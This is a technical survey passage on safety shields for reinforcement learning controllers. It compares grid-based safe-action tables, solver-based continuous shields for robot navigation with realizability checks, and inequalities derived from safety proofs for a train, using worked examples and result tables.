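The underlying theory allows more than these algorithms deliver. The theorem for memoryless concretization covers every input in the maximal interface, so a shield may allow them all. This even helps with an ordinary safe-action table. Suppose the scalar plant is at x = 0.3 and the table comes from the grid {−1, 0, 1}. The shield can allow any input whose possible next states, from this exact position, stay within the successor cells of a table entry:

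| Rule | Inputs allowed at x = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Safe-action table | −1 and 0 |
| Maximal interface of the two entries | [−1, −0.75] and [−0.15, 0.25] |
| Successor check | [−1, 0.45] |

The successor check is the same construction with a single action, "stay in the winning region", whose successors are all the winning cells. It follows that feedback laws do not have to supply the agent's choices. They are useful for computing a larger winning region and as a fallback. A shield could combine the two as follows:

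1. In the fixed-point computation, keep a cell if some feedback law within the input limits sends all of it into the remaining cells.
2. Store one such law for every cell that survives.
3. At run time, accept any proposal that passes the successor check, and otherwise apply the stored law.

The proof is the same as for the successor check with a table, since the stored law also keeps the state in the winning region. In the scalar plant, the single law u = −0.6x makes all of [−1, 1] winning. If the agent proposes −0.2 at x = 0.8, the state could reach 1.1, so the shield applies −0.48 instead. With the grid {−1, 0, 1}, the shield would have to apply −1.

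The first step is difficult because there are infinitely many laws to try. Ait Si and colleagues note that the fixed-point algorithm has the same form for a finite model and for the real system, but they run it on the finite model. The optimization of Calbert, Egidio and Jungers could find the laws, but it handles one target ellipsoid at a time, and the remaining region is a union of many cells. Their abstraction also ends at the target, so a shield would need another law to hold the system there or lead it back into the other ellipsoids.

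No method published in 2025 or 2026 seems to combine feedback laws with the full set of safe continuous inputs for general nonlinear systems, but several come close in special cases. Saoud and colleagues consider monotone plants with one-sided limits, where every input below a permitted one is also permitted, so they need to store only the largest permitted input for each cell. In their vehicle example, ten sampled inputs yield a continuous range in every winning cell, though the sampling still affects where each range ends.

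*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a 2025 paper, avoids both the state grid and the input grid. An engineer writes a model of the system in a formal logic and proves it safe. The proof yields a fallback policy and a monitor, which is a program that accepts or rejects any continuous action in any state. For a train that must stop in time, the fallback is to brake with maximal force. The monitor accepts exactly the actions that the model's controller permits, so it is only as permissive as the controller the engineer managed to prove safe.

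For interval models with random disturbances, the formula of Delimpaltadakis and colleagues could also provide a set of allowed actions. In the convex case, the actions whose worst-case value exceeds a threshold form a union of convex sets, one for each pivot, and an agent could apply a ray or generator mask within one of these sets. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from such a threshold on the probability of staying safe, but its agent uses Q-learning on a finite list of actions.

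*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) analyses a further problem with thresholds. Suppose the probability of an accident may be at most 10 per cent, and the agent passes through two states that each offer an action with a 10 per cent risk. Either action is acceptable alone, but taking both gives a 19 per cent risk of an accident. There is therefore no single largest set of safe actions, whereas there is one when the risk limit is zero. A shield that assumes the worst about the other state forbids both actions. The paper proves that there is always a "saturated" shield, which could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. There may be many such shields, so the designer has to choose where the agent may take risks.

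## A navigation shield that computes continuous safe actions with a solver

Feedback laws remove the input grid but still need cells to define where the system is safe. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) uses neither an input grid nor cells for collision avoidance. Its shield for a mobile robot consists of formulas over real numbers. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield calls a solver, a program that either finds numbers satisfying a set of formulas or reports that none exist.

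### Rules instead of a table

The robot has to reach a target without a map of the obstacles. It measures its distance to them with 23 lidar beams spaced about 15 degrees apart. At each step, the agent outputs a turn a₁ (positive to the right) and a distance a₀ (negative for reversing), both real numbers. The robot turns, then drives.

The rule for turning compares each beam's reading with a precomputed threshold. If any reading is at or below its threshold, the robot must not turn right, and a mirrored rule covers left turns. The rule for driving uses each beam's reading l and its angle θ, measured clockwise from the robot's left. After the turn, the angle is θ' = θ − a₁. If l·|cos θ'| ≤ W/2, where W is the robot's width, the detected object lies in the robot's path, and the distance must satisfy

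a₀ + H < l·|sin θ'|

where H accounts for the position of the lidar on the robot.

Suppose W is 0.4, H is 0.1, and a beam detects an object 0.5 away, 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If the robot drives straight, it passes the object, so this beam sets no limit on a₀. After a 30-degree right turn, the object is directly ahead, and a₀ must be below 0.4. After a 60-degree right turn, the robot would pass the object on the other side, so the beam again sets no limit. The safe actions therefore form a non-convex set, which the ray and generator masks could not handle but a solver can.

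Hand-written rules can also exclude safe actions. The thresholds for turning depend on the largest possible turn, so if that turn would cause a collision, the rule forbids even a one-degree turn.

A robot that obeys only these rules may move back and forth in front of an obstacle, so Kim and colleagues added a rule against loops. The shield keeps a queue of recent poses and actions, divides poses and actions into cells, and forbids an action if the queue holds an entry with the same pose cell and action cell. It uses the action cells only to ban repetitions, so any other real-valued action that passes the collision rules goes through unchanged.

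### Realizability

A set of rules is satisfiable if some state and action satisfy it together. A shield needs the stronger property of realizability: whatever the surroundings do, a safe action must exist. Only states that the shielded robot can reach matter for this, but Kim and colleagues check every possible sensor reading o and queue h:

for all o and h, there is an action a that satisfies the rules

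They acknowledge that including unreachable states may make the check too cautious.

The scalar plant x' = 1.5x + u + w illustrates how a realizability check differs from a fixed-point computation. Suppose the rule requires the next state to lie in [−2, 2]. At x = 1.95, even u = −1 can lead to 2.025, so the rule is not realizable. On a fine enough grid, the fixed-point computation would discard such states and keep a region close to [−1.8, 1.8]. The realizability check only detects the problem, and the engineer has to find a stricter rule.

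The range of available actions can decide whether a rule is realizable. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the environment picks a number x at each step and the controller answers with a number y. If x < 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x ≥ 2, the current y must be less than x. With real numbers, the controller can always answer 1.5. With whole numbers, the environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because no whole number lies between 1 and 2. An input grid with spacing 1 therefore makes this realizable rule unrealizable.

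Rodríguez and colleagues developed a method that finds such winning sequences automatically, so that an engineer can see why a check failed. It searches for environment moves that break the rules whatever the controller does, starting with one step and then allowing more. In the example, it finds no such sequence of one step, but with two steps it finds the sequence 1, 2.

The check itself must cover infinitely many numbers. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields with a technique called Boolean abstraction. For the example above it works as follows:

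1. List the inequalities in the rules: x < 2, y > 1 and y < x.
2. Group the values of x by the combinations of true and false that the controller can produce with its choice of y. With whole numbers, the groups are x < 2, x = 2 and x > 2.
3. Solve the finite game in which the environment picks a group and the controller picks a combination.

The groups resemble grid cells, but the inequalities determine their boundaries. Unlike a game on a grid, the finite game has a solution exactly when the original problem does.

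The shield can still be too strict. Rodríguez and colleagues note that the check remains correct if it omits groups that leave the controller more options than another group does. This saves time, but the shield then treats inputs in the omitted groups as if they left fewer options, so it overrides some safe outputs.

Rules that refer to earlier values can make realizability undecidable, so no algorithm is guaranteed to finish with an answer. Kim and colleagues avoid this by rewriting such rules. For example, they replace "the position equals the previous position plus the previous move" with "if the position plus the move lies in region r, the next position will lie in r." This requires a finite number of regions and a next state fully determined by the current state and action, so the theorem does not cover random disturbances.

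### What happens without the check

Kim and colleagues ran the shield for 500 episodes in each of nine settings without first checking realizability, and counted the episodes in which the solver found no safe action.

| Queue length | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 30 action cells and a queue of 100, the tests revealed no problem, but the offline check showed that the rules were not realizable. This is probably because a robot that stays in one place can fill the queue with actions from all 30 cells, and the loop rule then forbids every action. Finer action cells help because each ban removes less of the action range.

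For the other experiments, the paper gives 13 action cells and a queue length of 30 as the verified setting. That combination is not in the table, and by the same count it could ban every action, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

### One decision at run time

The shield handles each proposal as follows:

1. Insert the current sensor readings and the queue into the rules.
2. If the agent's action satisfies them, carry it out unchanged.
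3. Otherwise, ask an optimizer for the safe action closest to the proposal, with a time limit.
4. If the optimizer does not finish in time, ask the solver for any safe action.

In the navigation task, the closest safe action is the one that changes the turn a₁ least, and the optimizer may return any safe distance a₀. Unlike the nearest-command rule for the robot with 85 commands, this avoids adding metres to degrees, but the shield may change the agent's speed more than necessary.

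### Results

Kim and colleagues trained agents with PPO without a shield, then added the shield after training. Two agents were fully trained, two came from an earlier stage of training, and one was a trained agent without access to its lidar readings. Each result is an average over five seeds, with 100 runs per seed.

| Agent | Collisions, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, collision rules | Success, with loop rule | Success, with optimizer |
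|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3% | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Expert B | 3% | 88% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Moderate A | 1% | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Moderate B | 4% | 85% | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Without lidar | 78% | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |

The collision rules alone reduced collisions to zero for all five agents. For the four agents with lidar, the shield changed the success rate by at most five percentage points, with standard deviations of two to five points, so these gains are weak evidence of a benefit. For the agent without lidar, the collision rules alone turned many crashes into runs in which it oscillated until time ran out. The optimizer raised this agent's success rate from 47 to 69 per cent, probably because it needed far more corrections than the others.

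With the loop rule, the agent without lidar still collided in about 1 per cent of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to obstacles that the beams missed and suggest adding more beams. At a distance of one metre, neighbouring beams are about 26 centimetres apart, so a thin post can stand between them. Realizability guarantees that some action satisfies the rules, but the rules cover only what the sensors detect.

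In a second task, four agents had to cross a shared space while keeping a minimum distance from one another. Here the shield had access to all positions. Collision rates fell from 35–49 per cent to zero, and success rates rose from 53–66 per cent to 93–97 per cent. The agents had not learned to avoid each other, so the shield had a lot of room to improve their results.

The navigation experiments also included a version of PPO that learns to respect a safety constraint. Even the best models from 50 seeds collided in 5 to 9 per cent of runs, more often than the ordinary experts did.

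### Comparison with other shields

Kim and colleagues compare their method with three alternatives and with an earlier synthesis method. The main entries are:

| Method | Returns a safe action | Always has one | Can optimize the choice | Continuous states | Rules about the past | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple if-then conditions | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Solver without a realizability check | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
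| Finite shield of Alshiekh and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Kim and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Simple conditions can block an action but can replace it only with a default action, which may not be safe everywhere. A plain solver can find substitutes, but nothing guarantees that one exists.

Two entries for the finite shield seem too harsh. The three-second valve rule in Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example concerns the past, and their precomputed shield needs only a look-up at run time.

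The "no" for real time in the last row is the main weakness of the solver approach. Checking a proposal is quick because it only requires evaluating the formulas. The solver starts only when a proposal fails, usually when an obstacle is near and a delay is most dangerous. The optimizer has a time limit, but the solver it calls has none. Each query is probably small, since the sensor readings are known by then and only a₀ and a₁ remain unknown, but Kim and colleagues report neither the time per decision nor how often the shield intervened.

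### An inequality from a proof

A designer can avoid the solver by working out the safe actions on paper. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* does this for a train that must stop before a point e. The agent commands any acceleration u between −B and A, and at most T seconds pass before the next command. If the train responds exactly as commanded, the shield accepts u when

x + vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/(2B) ≤ e

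where x is the position and v the speed. The first three terms give the position after T seconds, and the last is the distance the train then needs to stop.

For a train travelling at 20 metres per second, 80 metres before the end point, with T = 1 second and A = B = 4 metres per second squared, the inequality accepts every command from −4 to about 1.7. A safe-action table with the inputs −4, 0 and 4 could offer at most −4 and 0. It would also need an entry for every cell of position and speed, whereas the inequality covers all of them.

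The inequality can replace the table because the winning region has a formula too. The train can stay safe exactly when x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, and the shield tests this condition for the state one cycle later, which is the successor check without a grid. Instead of checking realizability, we prove that some command always passes. With u = −B, the left side of the inequality simplifies to x + v²/(2B), which is at most e in every winning state, so the fallback of full braking is always available. In the example, a proposal of 1.8 would trigger full braking, although 1.7 is safe. A designer could avoid this jump by solving the quadratic inequality for the largest safe u.

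The method also covers trains that respond imperfectly, with a true acceleration of θu + φ. The shield estimates bounds on θ and φ from measurements and becomes more permissive as they tighten. The published inequality for this case multiplies u by the upper bound on θ, which overestimates braking when u is negative. If θ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and φ is 0, the shield in the example accepts −0.4. But if θ is 0.8, the train will overrun the end point by about 0.4 metres even under full braking. Using the larger of the products of u with the two bounds on θ would fix this.

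The paper gives that inequality as a worked example but does not test it in an experiment. In the paper's train experiments, the agent chooses only between braking and accelerating, but two other tasks have continuous actions. In one, a robot must find a bridge across a river at night. In the other, an aircraft must avoid an intruder, and the shield allows a vertical acceleration if the aircraft could still end up far enough above or below the intruder. Unshielded agents crashed on average 326 times while learning the river task and 987 times while learning the aircraft task. Shielded agents never crashed, and their final returns were about the same.

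### The price compared with a grid

| | Grid-based shield | Rules and a solver | Inequality from a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | a model and bounds on its next states | a model and rules, revised if the check fails | a model, an invariant and parts of the proof |
| Work at run time | a look-up or a successor check | a rule check and sometimes a solver call | evaluating a formula |
| Dynamics | nonlinear, with bounded disturbances, in few dimensions | next state known exactly where the rules need it | differential equations, possibly with unknown terms |

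The proofs require expertise but not always much time. The case studies in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* produced 32 statements to prove. The proof software proved 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user can prove the others in under an hour. At run time, the shields added 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step, mostly to estimate unknown quantities. Checking the action and computing a fallback took about 0.05 to 0.23 milliseconds in unoptimized Python.

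The engineer must also do some of the reasoning that a grid computation automates. The navigation rules check only one step ahead, which is enough for a robot that can stop at once. For a train, a one-step rule would detect the end point too late, so the engineer has to include the braking distance. If a system has no simple formula for its safe states, the fixed-point computation may be the only practical way to find them.

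Formulas scale better than a grid as the number of sensor readings grows. Dividing each of the 23 lidar readings into just two intervals would give 8.4 million cells, before counting the robot's pose, and each additional beam would double the size of the grid. The driving rule instead repeats one short formula for each beam, so an additional beam adds only one formula.
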